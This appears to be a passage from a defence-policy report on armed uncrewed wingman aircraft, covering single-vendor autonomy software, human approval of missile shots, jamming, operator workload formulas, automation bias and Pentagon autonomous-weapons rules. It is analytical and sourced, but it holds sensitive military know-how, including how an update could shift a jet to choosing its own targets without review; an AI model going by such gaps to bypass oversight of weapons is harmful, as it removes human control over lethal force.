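Baykar, which makes the widely exported TB2 drone, builds both the Kızılelma jet and the software that flies it. The aircraft first flew in December 2022. In late November 2025, off the Black Sea coast near Sinop, it shot down a jet-powered target drone with a Turkish Gökdoğan missile, guided by a radar from the Turkish company Aselsan. Turkish F-16s flew with it.

Baykar called the Kızılelma test the first time an uncrewed aircraft had hit a jet target with an air-to-air missile from beyond visual range. Australia's MQ-28 destroyed a target little more than a week later. The Turkish test relied more on the aircraft's own sensors, since Kızılelma's radar tracked the target, while the Australian test relied more on the links between aircraft. Testers controlled the target's flight in both cases.

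A month later, Baykar flew two Kızılelmas in close formation and said they did so autonomously. The company planned to start deliveries in 2026. If its account is right, it did this about ten months before Hivemind flew several American CCAs in formation, and without having to integrate another company's software.

Having one maker simplifies this kind of work. When the jet responds late to a command, the firm can read the code on both sides of the interface, and its engineers can change the flight software to suit the tactics. But the Turkish state can't compare software as easily as the Air Force did when two programs flew the same tasks on one jet. If it compares Kızılelma with another aircraft, such as Turkish Aerospace's Anka-3, it can't tell whether the airframe or the software made the difference.

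Baykar still depends on other suppliers and on the state. Aselsan and the state research institute that developed Gökdoğan supply essential parts, and Kızılelma's engines have come from Ukraine. The state has influence as Baykar's home customer and controls its exports. Türkiye has no detailed public policy, comparable to Directive 3000.09, on when the aircraft may select a target.

### What is known about China

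Public information about China's uncrewed combat aircraft comes mostly from parades, air shows and official video. China first paraded the GJ-11, a stealthy flying wing, in 2019 and showed it again in a September 2025 parade. Satellite photographs from 2025 showed GJ-11s at Shigatse, an air base in Tibet. In November 2025 the Chinese air force released footage of a GJ-11 flying with a J-20 fighter and a J-16D electronic warfare jet.

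Those sources are good evidence that the GJ-11 exists in some numbers and can fly near crewed fighters. The video can't show who was directing the drone. A J-20 pilot might have been giving it orders, a ground crew might have been flying it, or it might have been following a preplanned route. Outside analysts often suggest that the second crew member in the two-seat J-20 will direct drones. That's plausible, because directing drones would overload a single pilot, but they are inferring it from the extra seat.

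There is less evidence about the FH-97A. A subsidiary of the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation showed a model of it at the Zhuhai air show in 2022. Its designers told state media that it could scout ahead of a crewed fighter, carry extra missiles and draw enemy fire. Almost every aircraft in this section is intended for these uses, and a display model is not evidence that the FH-97A can do any of them. Analysts can infer something about its intended role from its resemblance to American designs, but nothing about its software.

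Chinese researchers are working on the software. State media reported in 2021 that an AI had beaten an experienced pilot, Fang Guoyu, in simulated combat. In 2023 the South China Morning Post described an experiment in which a small AI-controlled drone beat one flown remotely by a person, within about 90 seconds. This work resembles American research from a few years earlier, but nobody outside China can say whether the GJ-11 uses any of it.

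State ownership of the manufacturers might make it easier for Beijing to order them to share software. They may still not share it, because large state companies also compete for orders and guard their work.

### Speed and bargaining power

Aircraft from a single maker have not gone from first flight to first missile shot sooner, as they should have if that arrangement were much faster. The YFQ-44A took about nine months and the YFQ-42A about 15, while Kızılelma took almost three years to fire its first air-to-air missile and the MQ-28 almost five.

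The comparison is rough because the American jets fired at digital targets, their programme has far more money, and Baykar and Boeing started years earlier, when there was less to copy. It also measures the aircraft at least as much as the software. Still, it does not support the idea that buying autonomy separately must slow a programme down. Delays are more likely later, when an air force has to approve each new combination of software and jet.

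The effect on bargaining power is clearer. In the previous section's example, a $60 million switching cost let the existing software supplier charge an extra $100,000 per aircraft per year. Suppose instead that the aircraft maker allows only its own software on the jet, so switching means replacing 150 aircraft at $30 million each. Spread over the same four years, that cost comes to $7.5 million per aircraft per year.

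Any government would resist paying such a premium, and it could threaten to stop buying the jets. But the threat is credible mainly before the fleet arrives, which puts Germany in a good position. It has several bidders, no fleet of these jets yet and a copy of some mission software. Germany has already awarded strike-drone contracts for three competing systems, and The Next Web's *Boeing upgrades the Ghost Bat with internal weapons and longer range* takes this as a sign that it might split this order too.

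### National control and export

An air force has national control over its autonomy software if it can inspect the software, change it and keep using it when a foreign government objects. Buying from a domestic company makes it easier to keep using the software despite foreign objections, but doesn't guarantee that the air force can inspect or change it. Türkiye may be less exposed to foreign pressure over Kızılelma's software than Germany would be with an imported package, but Baykar could still withhold the code from the Turkish air force.

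The Valkyrie's airframe and mission system can come from different suppliers. The US Marines are putting Northrop's mission system on the aircraft, and Airbus is putting a German one on the same basic airframe. That could let Germany change how its jets fight without sending its tactics to an American company. Germany would still depend on the United States for the airframe, many spare parts and any American missiles, and Washington could restrict those even if Germany owned all the code.

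Separating the airframe from the mission software also changes what a company can export. Kratos can sell an airframe to a country that wouldn't accept American mission software, and the US government can approve the jet without exporting its most sensitive tactics. Boeing offered German engineers a part in the MQ-28's software work and is discussing exports with several other countries. But an aircraft sold without mission software is of little use to a buyer that has no domestic company like Helsing or Airbus to supply it.

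That buyer would probably prefer a complete package from Baykar. Baykar has sold the TB2 to more than 30 countries, most of which had no company able to write autonomy software for it. A country that buys Kızılelma this way gets a working system sooner, but will need Baykar's agreement each time it wants to update the jet's software for a new threat.

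## Who decides to fire, and how many aircraft can one person supervise?

When the U.S. Air Force announced the first missile shot from a CCA in July 2026, it promised that CCA "will not autonomously employ weapons" and that only a human decides on release. In the same announcement, General Dale White, who manages the service's most critical weapon programmes, said the aircraft can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters".

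Both statements can be true if a human makes the decision and software carries it out. The more specific the decision, the more control the human has. If a pilot orders one shot at one aircraft within the next 20 seconds, the software has almost nothing left to decide. A pilot who draws a box on the map and permits attacks on any fighter inside it has also defined parameters, but the software chooses the target. UK Defence Journal takes the Air Force to mean that a human both sets the parameters and authorises the shot, which is the natural reading. The Air Force hasn't published the parameters it used.

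In February, officials promised only that humans would keep the authority to release weapons "through the developmental testing process", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCAs Start Carrying Inert Missiles, Live Fire Shots Expected Later This Year*. By July, human oversight had become a "foundational principle" of the programme, with no end date.

### The missile shots of July and November 2026

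After the YFQ-44A flew carrying an inert AIM-120, the standard American medium-range air-to-air missile, the test team checked the jet's data link to the missile. In a simulated environment, the team also checked whether the jet carried out an operator's commands precisely. A missile needs the target's position before launch, so a fault in the data link could send it to the wrong place even if the operator's decision to fire was sound.

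Anduril's Mark Shushnar described the shot in Breaking Defense's *In first, Air Force fires live shot off CCA wingman drone*. The jet took off from Edwards, and Anduril's Lattice software received a target track, which is a running estimate of where a target is and where it is going. An operator then ordered the jet to engage, and it fired.

| Step | Human's part | Software's part |
|---|---|---|
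| Creating the target | The test team set up a digital target | None reported |
| Tracking it | None reported | Lattice took in the track |
| Ordering the attack | An operator told the jet to engage | Carried the order to the jet |
| Reaching a firing position | None reported | Presumably flew the jet there and timed the shot |
| Releasing the missile | No separate command reported | The jet fired as instructed |

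Shushnar mentions only one human action during the attack, the order to engage. In the sortie at the start of this report, the invented pilot designates the targets and later gives a separate order to fire. Anduril may have left out a second command for brevity. If there wasn't one, the order to engage was also the decision to release the weapon, and some time may have passed before the missile left the jet. Two aircraft closing at a combined 500 metres per second cover 15 kilometres between them in 30 seconds, enough time for an airliner or a friendly fighter to appear. The operator's control then depends on being able to cancel the order, and neither Anduril nor the Air Force has described how that works.

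An Air Force spokesperson said in Air Force Times' *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A* (2026) that the missile was inert, so it presumably had a working motor but no explosive warhead. General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force's chief of staff, told Breaking Defense that the missile was "tracking the target". The target existed only as data, so the missile was probably following positions that the test team's computers supplied. Wilsbach declined to give more details, for security reasons.

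The test is good evidence that a person's order can pass through the software to a missile. It provides no evidence about identification, because the test team already knew what the target was. It also couldn't show whether operators would refuse a bad shot, because the operator had no reason to refuse this one.

The operator was probably on the ground. Crewed fighters flew alongside both CCA prototypes that summer but did not control them, according to *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026). Shushnar called the shot a "beyond-line-of-sight strike". If the phrase describes the operator's radio link, the order went through a satellite or another relay, which adds some delay. It could also mean that the target was over the horizon from the jet.

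In November the YFQ-42A fired an AIM-120 at another digital target, in a test based at the Navy's China Lake weapons station in California. *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026) quotes an Air Force account of the same preparations, including checks that the jet carried out operator commands precisely. The account doesn't describe the commands.

This missile came from an internal bay, while the YFQ-44A carries its missiles on one mounting under each wing (Trevithick, 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury 'Fighter Drone' Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*). A bay keeps the missile hidden from radar, but software has to open the doors, confirm that they are open and push the missile clear before its motor lights. It makes sense to automate these steps because no pilot would want to approve each one, so "autonomous" weapon employment need not mean that the software chose the target.

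### When the link fails

The Air Force said in its July statement that a human operator is in command of the aircraft "at all times", but no radio link can guarantee that under jamming. A jet that loses contact might fly home, circle until the link returns, keep patrolling without shooting, or complete an attack that the pilot had already ordered. US policy forbids a semi-autonomous jet from picking new targets after losing contact, but does not rule out completing the ordered attack.

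Suppose a pilot orders an uncrewed jet to make an attack that will take 30 seconds to set up, and jamming cuts the link after ten. If the jet carries on, the pilot can't call off the attack after learning that the target is friendly. If it breaks off, an enemy can escape any attack by jamming the link in time. Engineers could make each permission to shoot expire after, say, 40 seconds. A longer limit would make jamming less useful but give the situation more time to change. The Air Force has not said which approach its jets use.

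Officials rarely speak publicly about lost links. In January 2025 Major General Joseph Kunkel, then the Air Force's director of force design, said that with a person in an aircraft next to the drone, "the chances of it getting cut off are less, we think", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*. A nearby transmitter is harder to jam because radio signals weaken with the square of distance. A transmitter 30 kilometres away gives a signal 100 times stronger than an identical one 300 kilometres away.

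A second link also helps. General Atomics has paired an F-35 with an MQ-20 through satellites in low orbit, according to MOAA's *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*. If two links each fail 10% of the time, and the failures are independent, both fail at once 1% of the time. That rate would be much higher if an enemy jammed both links at once.

Companies advertise software that needs the link less. Army Recognition's *U.S. Air Force Deploys Open Autonomy System* reports that Shield AI presents Hivemind as able to complete missions without human intervention. A jet without a link could still do valuable work, such as searching, acting as a decoy and flying home, so the article overstates the problem when it argues that a CCA loses its value if it needs perfect communications. But the jet couldn't start a new attack under the Air Force's rule, so an enemy who jams the link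 for ten minutes prevents the jets from firing their missiles for most of that time. An air force losing a war would be under great pressure to relax the rule.

### Seconds to decide

Even with a perfect link, the pilot may have too little time to consider each target. Suppose enemy fighters appear 80 kilometres away, the two sides close at a combined 600 metres per second, and the pilot wants to shoot before the distance falls to 50 kilometres. The pilot then has 50 seconds, or 40 if the software takes ten seconds to form steady tracks. At 15 seconds per decision, that is enough to consider two aircraft properly. If there are four, the pilot must rush, let some of them come closer than 50 kilometres, or approve them as a group.

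Approving targets in advance saves that time. It works well for a runway, because a runway doesn't move. With aircraft, the approval has to attach to a track, and a track can end up on the wrong aircraft. For example, a pilot might approve two of four aircraft, and an approved one might then pass so close to an unapproved one that the radar briefly shows a single object. When they separate, the software has to work out which is which. If it swaps them, the jet will attack an aircraft that the pilot meant to spare, and its records will show a valid human approval.

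Engineers can reduce this risk by having the software cancel an approval whenever a track becomes doubtful, but the pilot must then decide again, perhaps at the busiest moment of the fight. The Air Force has said publicly that a human decides on release, but not how long before release the human may decide, or whether one decision can cover several targets.

### A recommendation the operator can't check

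Even with enough time, a pilot needs evidence on which to base a decision. If the display shows only the word "hostile" beside a symbol, the pilot can approve the software's conclusion but cannot test it.

Suppose software labels aircraft as hostile or harmless and is right 95% of the time for both kinds. It examines 1,000 aircraft, of which 100 are hostile. It correctly labels 95 of those as hostile, but also labels 45 of the 900 harmless ones as hostile, so 45 of its 140 "hostile" labels (32%) are wrong. An operator who approves an attack on every aircraft labeled hostile would attack 45 harmless ones.

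An operator might also have an independent check that is right 80% of the time, such as a transponder reply or another aircraft's radar. If the operator approves an attack only when the check agrees with the software, there are 76 attacks on hostile aircraft and nine on harmless ones. The share of attacks that are mistakes falls to about 11%, but 19 more hostile aircraft escape. In airspace that civilian traffic has left, more of the contacts would be hostile and both error rates would be lower.

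The human operator adds safety here only if they have information the software didn't use. Someone judging from the same radar data would often repeat the software's mistake. So a CCA display should show which sensors support an identification and whether anything contradicts it. None of the public descriptions of the July and November shots includes what the operator could see.

Pilots of crewed fighters already fire at symbols on a screen. An F-22 pilot shooting beyond visual range relies on a computer's track and often on a controller in another aircraft. But the pilot can point the F-22's own radar, has watched the track develop, and knows from training when that radar tends to be wrong. An uncrewed jet 30 kilometres ahead may send back only the results of its analysis, partly to save radio capacity.

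### The fan-out formula

Each extra aircraft adds to the decisions one person has to make. Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can run the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can do useful work without attention. If it then needs a certain interaction time from its operator, the fan-out is

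$$F=\frac{T_{\text{neglect}}+T_{\text{interaction}}}{T_{\text{interaction}}}$$

Suppose a jet works well alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of an operator's attention. One operator can handle four jets, because four 20-second interactions fit into each 80-second cycle. If each interaction takes 60 seconds, the cycle lasts 120 seconds and the operator can handle only two jets.

Interaction time is hard to measure because nobody can see which robot a person is thinking about. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood therefore measured how long robots stayed active and how many a person could run, then calculated interaction time from the equation.

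The formula assumes that the aircraft are identical and independent, that their requests arrive one at a time, and that the operator does nothing else. In the example with four jets, the operator is busy for all 80 seconds. An F-22 pilot who must spend half the time flying and watching for threats can manage two.

Requests also arrive together in combat, when several jets detect the same enemy. In Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV’s*, a presentation on earlier research, the delays fall into three kinds. An aircraft waits while the operator understands and solves its problem, it may wait in a queue while the operator helps another one, and it may wait because the operator hasn't yet noticed that the situation has changed. The basic formula covers only the time spent on the problem. One way to include the other two is to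 add them to the interaction time:

$$F=\frac{T_{\text{neglect}}}{T_{\text{interaction}}+W}+1$$

*W* is the average time lost to queues and to noticing changes. When *W* is zero, the formula gives the same answer as before. If *W* is 20 seconds, the fan-out in the 60-and-20-second example drops from 4 to 2.5, so the operator can handle two jets properly.

In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) used a simulation of identical, independent drones to test how wait times affect the number one operator can supervise. Including wait times cut the predicted number by up to 67%, mostly because operators were slow to notice changes. The prediction still fell by 36% under management by exception, where the software acts unless the operator objects.

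The Air Force has ruled out management by exception for CCA weapon release, and its operators have to approve each attack. That takes more attention than letting an attack proceed by default, so the fall would probably be greater than 36% for an armed CCA, at least when it is choosing targets and needs approval to fire.

Coordination between the jets could let one pilot supervise more of them. If mission autonomy accepts one order for a pair and divides the task between them, the pilot interacts with the pair instead of with each jet, and the number of aircraft can double without doubling the pilot's workload. The drones in the simulation operated independently, so they lacked this advantage. It helps more with searching an area than with identifying four separate targets.

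### How many jets per pilot?

From 2022 on, Air Force leaders suggested that one crewed fighter might direct two to five CCAs. Kunkel said in January 2025 that tests and simulations supported a ratio "bigger than we thought", with simple algorithms and only "a little bit of AI sprinkled in". The exact number is classified. On the same day, Jim Taiclet, the head of Lockheed Martin, said an F-35 could already control up to eight drones, though Lockheed sells the F-35 and so gains from a high number.

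General Mark Kelly, then head of the Air Force's combat command, was more cautious in 2023 and wanted pilots to learn to work with one CCA before taking on more, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. These views conflict less than they seem to, because the amount of work involved in controlling a jet can vary widely. On a quiet patrol, a jet might need 20 seconds of attention after every ten minutes alone, and the basic formula then gives a fan-out of 31. In a fight, the same jet might need 20 seconds of attention after every 20 seconds alone, which gives a fan-out of two. A pilot could therefore lead eight jets to a battle but be able to supervise the shots of only two.

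An air force could move some supervision out of the fighter. CSIS's 2024 paper *Cockpit or Command Center?* argues for control from the cockpit when a mission needs quick adjustments and from a command centre when it needs many aircraft to act together. In one example, F-35s are hunting enemy fighters with CCAs when a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away comes under threat. A commander can send the CCAs to protect it while the F-35s continue their mission at greater risk.

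Unlike a fighter pilot, someone in a command centre or in the back of a radar aircraft doesn't have to fly while supervising, so they could each control more jets. In Australia's missile test of December 2025, the crew of an E-7A radar plane authorised the MQ-28's shot. But orders that have to travel further are easier to jam. If control passes from a fighter to a command centre during an attack, both crews also need to know who has the authority to fire.

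### What pilots have tried in flight

In a test announced in July 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries in an air combat training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. Hodges (2025), in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, reports that the flight reduced the pilots' workload and improved their situational awareness, but gives no measurements.

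It isn't clear what baseline the lower workload was measured against. Directing two extra aircraft surely takes more work than flying alone, so Hodges may mean that the software made the Valkyries easier to direct than earlier drones, or that they took over some of the fighter's tasks. Comparing the two fighters could have been useful, because the F-15E has a second crew member and the F-16C doesn't. If the F-15E crew made better decisions than the F-16C pilot with the same two drones, the Air Force would have a reason to have two-seat crews direct CCAs.

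An F-22 pilot used a tablet to direct one MQ-20 over Nevada in October 2025. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* dates the flight to 17 October, while Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) gives 21 October. L3Harris provided the radios and data link, and General Atomics and its partners paid for the flight.

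A tablet is a cheap way to add controls to a cockpit without rewriting the fighter's own software. It is less practical in a hard turn, because a half-kilogram tablet feels like 2.5 kilograms at 5 g and the pilot has to look down at it instead of outside. The public accounts don't report how long each command took, which is needed to calculate fan-out with the formula.

In the October 2026 flight, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A through simulated combat tasks. This was closer to the planned use, but the pilot again directed only one uncrewed aircraft.

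Navy researchers had F-35 pilots use touch-screen tablets to direct several CCAs in the Joint Simulation Environment, according to Naval Aviation News (2026). Simulators are well suited to studying workload because researchers can give many pilots the same fight, first with two CCAs to direct and then with four, and count their mistakes. The Navy has not published such a comparison.

In these flights, one pilot directed at most two uncrewed aircraft, and none of the accounts describes a pilot approving a real missile shot. Kunkel may be right about higher ratios, since the Air Force has classified results, but the public flight record can't confirm them.

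### Trust and automation bias

To supervise well, a pilot needs to trust the software about as much as its reliability justifies. A pilot who trusts it too little checks everything and has no time to supervise a second jet, while one who trusts it too much approves its mistakes.

As part of its ACE programme, DARPA tried to measure pilots' trust in AI that flies the aircraft. Researchers at the University of Iowa fitted a small L-29 jet with sensors that recorded the physical responses of an evaluation pilot in the back seat. This pilot worked on a separate battle-management task while an AI appeared to fly the jet, but a safety pilot in front was moving the controls, following cues from an algorithm. The researchers compared the time the evaluation pilot spent looking outside to check on the flying with the time spent on the task.

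Tracking where pilots look is a clever measure because they can't easily fake it, but a pilot who stops looking outside may either trust the software or have too much to do. DARPA described the method in 2021 without giving scores. The method measured trust in an AI's flying, and a pilot may reasonably trust software to fly a turn but not to identify an aircraft.

Psychologists have better data on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulator, some with help from a mostly reliable computer. When the computer failed to report an event, the students using it noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. When the computer recommended a wrong action, students followed the recommendation about 65% of the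 time, even though accurate gauges showed it was wrong.

A related experiment tested airline pilots, who might take the task more seriously than students. When they received a false engine-fire warning in a simulator, they shut the engine down, although other instruments showed no fire. About two-thirds later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from a human or an AI. People with a little experience of AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. Although the participants were members of the public looking at pictures, not pilots in combat, the result suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than no course or a long one.

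In March 2003, a US Patriot missile battery near the border of Kuwait and Iraq classified a returning British Tornado as an enemy missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, fired, and killed both airmen. A human made the decision to fire, as the Air Force's rule for CCA would require. British investigators found that Patriot crews had learned to react quickly and to trust the system. The Tornado's identification transponder was probably not working, so the crew also lacked the evidence most likely to contradict the software.

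### Does approval become a formality?

Some critics of military AI expect the operator's approval to become a formality, even if operators aren't lazy. If software is right 98 times out of 100, an operator learns from experience that checking is usually a waste of time, and checking may be dangerous when an enemy is about to shoot. At that accuracy, 20 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong. If pilots accept wrong advice as often as the students in the 1999 experiment did, they will stop seven of those mistakes and approve 13.

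Better software makes fewer mistakes but may also lead pilots to check it less. Suppose the software makes 20 mistakes and pilots catch about one in three, so about 13 get through. If a better version makes ten mistakes but pilots catch only one in ten, nine get through. The improvement is still worth having, but it reduces the mistakes that get through by only about 30%, even though the software makes half as many.

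Supporters of delegation reply that having to approve every small step reduces a person's control. CSIS argues that pilots are already overwhelmed with information, and that CCAs that can't act on a commander's intent would give them more than the human mind can process. Military Times (2026) says the aim is to let pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command authority. A pilot might spend 20 seconds before the fight giving one precise order that specifies the target, area, time limit and number of missiles, and then have time to watch for problems.

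This is the better argument for flying, searching and positioning, where the pilot can state the limits clearly and the jet can measure whether it is inside them. It's much weaker for identification, because time limits, map boundaries and runtime monitors can't catch a wrong label. To catch one, the pilot needs independent evidence and enough time to look at it, even if this means supervising two jets in a fight instead of eight.

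High approval rates can't settle the disagreement, because a pilot who approves 99% of recommendations may be inattentive or may have excellent software. The Air Force could find out which by planting wrong recommendations in simulated fights and counting how many the pilots reject. If pilots rejected all of 30 planted errors, the Air Force could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten under those conditions. It would then have to repeat the test with two, four and eight jets, since pilots who catch every error from one aircraft may miss most of them when supervising eight.

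## What rules govern autonomy in armed aircraft, and who can change them?

The Air Force has promised that a human will decide on every missile release from a CCA, but it could withdraw that promise on its own. Directive 3000.09, which covers the whole US military, is looser. It is an internal policy that the deputy secretary of defense signs, so the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

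On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update its rules on autonomy in weapons. It is unclear whether the update has appeared. The January 2023 version is the latest whose contents are certain, though a newer text may have replaced parts of it.

### What "human judgment" means

A Department of Defense directive requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* rejects the common belief, shared by some in the military, that this means a human must approve every shot. It calls Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the Pentagon's counter-drone office, "simply wrong" for saying in February 2021 that existing policy required a human "to authorize the engagement". Michael Horowitz,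 who led the directive's 2023 update, told Breaking Defense (2023) that it sets requirements and does not prohibit any particular weapon.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) says human judgment covers broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. A commander could let the software pick every target and still exercise that judgment by choosing a patrol area where only enemy aircraft are likely to fly, limiting the patrol to an hour and checking that the software has passed tests for those conditions.

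The US government has called "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right amount of human judgment differs between weapons and situations. This flexibility is reasonable for a policy that has to cover both a ship's last-second missile defences and a jet on a long patrol. It also means nobody can point to a minimum amount of judgment and show that a weapon falls below it.

Other parts of the directive are firmer. A weapon must complete its attack within the time, area and other limits that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. If jamming cuts a CCA's radio link while it is finishing an attack the pilot ordered, it has to stop once it passes those limits because it can't get that input.

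The weapon's display must also make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. The department wants technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. The jet can record what its sensors detected and how the software labelled it, which helps auditors, but explaining why a large neural network chose that label is much harder.

Before the military uses such a weapon, testers have to try it in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. The directive calls for "acceptable levels" of risk rather than zero risk, since a weapon could avoid all mistakes by never firing, but it sets no numerical limit. If testers show that a CCA attacks the wrong aircraft on fewer than one sortie in 1,000, they have no threshold in the directive for judging whether that is good enough.

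### Which weapons need senior approval

Most autonomous weapon systems need approval from each of three senior officials before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, they need approval again from each of the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman.

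At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets. They also want a test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, tests must have shown that the weapon performs reliably and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it starts behaving in unintended ways.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from these reviews, and a CCA could fall under any of the exemptions, depending on its task.

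| Exempt from senior review | What a CCA might do under the exemption |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode | Attack two aircraft that a pilot selected |
| Supervised local defence of bases or crewed vehicles against urgent or massed attacks, aimed at equipment | Shoot down a missile heading for the F-22 |
| Supervised defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles, aimed at equipment | Shoot down a missile heading for the CCA itself |
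| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | Jam a radar |

The exemption for defending crewed vehicles makes sense for incoming missiles, because an F-22 pilot may have only seconds to respond to several at once. It is harder to apply to the enemy fighter that launched them, because the exemption covers "materiel targets", meaning military equipment, and a fighter is equipment with a person inside. If officials decided that crewed fighters qualified, a CCA could choose its own targets in much of its escort work without senior review. The defence must be "local", which makes such a broad reading less plausible, but the directive doesn't give a distance.

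Officials must document that a weapon is exempt, both before formal development and before fielding, but they don't have to publish the document. The Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the process, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. Lawfare cites a Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through senior review as of 2019. Either no weapon had needed it or the approvals were secret.

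The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver doesn't remove the duties to test the weapon, review its legality and design it to allow human judgment. But only the senior review requires approval from officials outside the service buying the weapon.

### The same jet before and after an update

As the Air Force now describes it, a CCA attacks only targets that a human operator has chosen. That makes it a semi-autonomous weapon system, so it needs testing, a legal review and trained operators, but not senior review. The Air Force also requires a human to decide on weapon release.

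Suppose a software update lets the pilot draw a 100-kilometre square on the map and permit attacks on any enemy fighter that enters it during the next hour. The software would then select the targets, making the CCA an autonomous weapon system. Because its mission goes beyond defending something nearby, the update would need both senior reviews.

It isn't obvious when the first of these reviews should happen. For programmes outside the Pentagon's largest category, formal development begins after a preliminary design review at the end of early technology work, but a quarterly software release may never have one. The timing of the second review is clearer, because fielding means putting a weapon into operational use, however the military bought it. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so the Air Force could try the new function in an exercise before getting approval to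 field it.

Commanders can't avoid the reviews by leaving dormant code in the jet and activating it in a war, because the 2023 directive requires them to get specific approval before using a semi-autonomous weapon as an autonomous one. But they have to recognise when an order needs that approval. Colonel Pelini thought the policy was stricter than it was, and a commander in wartime could as easily think it was more permissive than it is.

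### Would anyone notice the change?

Testers would probably notice the update with the box. The directive requires them to identify new "operating states" after a change, and a change in how a weapon moves between states may require a full new round of operational testing. In simplified form, a CCA searches, tracks, waits for approval and then attacks. The update lets it go straight from tracking to attacking, without waiting for approval, a difference that would stand out in a comparison of the two versions.

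A subtler update might leave the states unchanged but let the software choose some of the targets. For example, when the pilot touches one aircraft on the display, the software might treat every aircraft within five kilometres as part of the selected group. A new version might also add any aircraft of the same type that joins the group later, although the pilot presses the same button and sees the same messages. Testers would find this change only if their tests included an aircraft that joined late.

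Retraining a neural network could have the same effect by accident. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon depends on the department's intent, so if nobody intended the change, the jet would arguably still count as semi-autonomous, but with a dangerous fault.

The vendor's engineers and the Air Force's programme office are best placed to catch such changes. Trump's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), helps a little by barring companies from materially modifying a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. But officials could approve a release without understanding what it does, particularly if they can't read the source code. The Pentagon's operational test office, which the 2025 cuts shrank, decides when changes need more testing.

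If the Pentagon continued to classify the jet as semi-autonomous, it wouldn't need senior approval or a waiver. It would then have no approval or waiver to report to Congress, and outsiders would probably learn nothing.

### The order to rewrite the directive

NSPM-11 requires yearly reviews of the directive in addition to the 90-day update, because AI is changing quickly. The administration argues that its predecessors slowed AI adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and allowed dangerous dependence on single vendors, while rival countries built autonomous weapons with little regard for human oversight. The order came during a push to use AI in large operations such as those in Venezuela and Iran, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

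The memorandum doesn't specify what the Pentagon should change in the directive. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, but also for testing and for AI that people can monitor and correct. The Pentagon could comply by shortening the senior review, abolishing it, or leaving it alone and clarifying a few definitions.

A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and Marine combat veteran, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a hasty update could lead to attacks on US troops, allies or civilians (Gallego, 2026). He also argued that an enemy would have a reason to deceive an autonomous weapon's software into killing civilians in a country that hosts US forces, because that country might then close its bases or airspace.

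This argument applies well to CCAs, which can't refuel in the air and so depend on bases fairly close to the fighting. Senator Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied the risk and how often it briefs allies about autonomous weapons in or passing through their territory. He requested answers by 26 June.

Gallego objected mainly to the speed, since no new text was public yet. Ninety days is short by the Pentagon's own standard. Breaking Defense reported details of the last revision in May 2022, and the department issued it eight months later. But the new revision could start from the 2023 text, and a few clarifications wouldn't need eight months.

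Critics also disagree about whether the 2023 directive is worth protecting. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons. Restoring it would solve little for critics who want a ban.

### Two proposals for the definitions

A semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example in which the group breaks up. A commander sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered to hide by the time the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt for them one by one, or whether the commander's original decision still covers the attacks.

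Aircraft make this problem much worse. A tank moving at 36 kilometres an hour travels 12 kilometres in 20 minutes, while a fighter flying at 250 metres per second covers the same distance in 48 seconds. If a CCA loses track of a fighter for two minutes, the fighter could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,800 square kilometres. If the CCA then finds a similar aircraft in that circle, it might be a different one.

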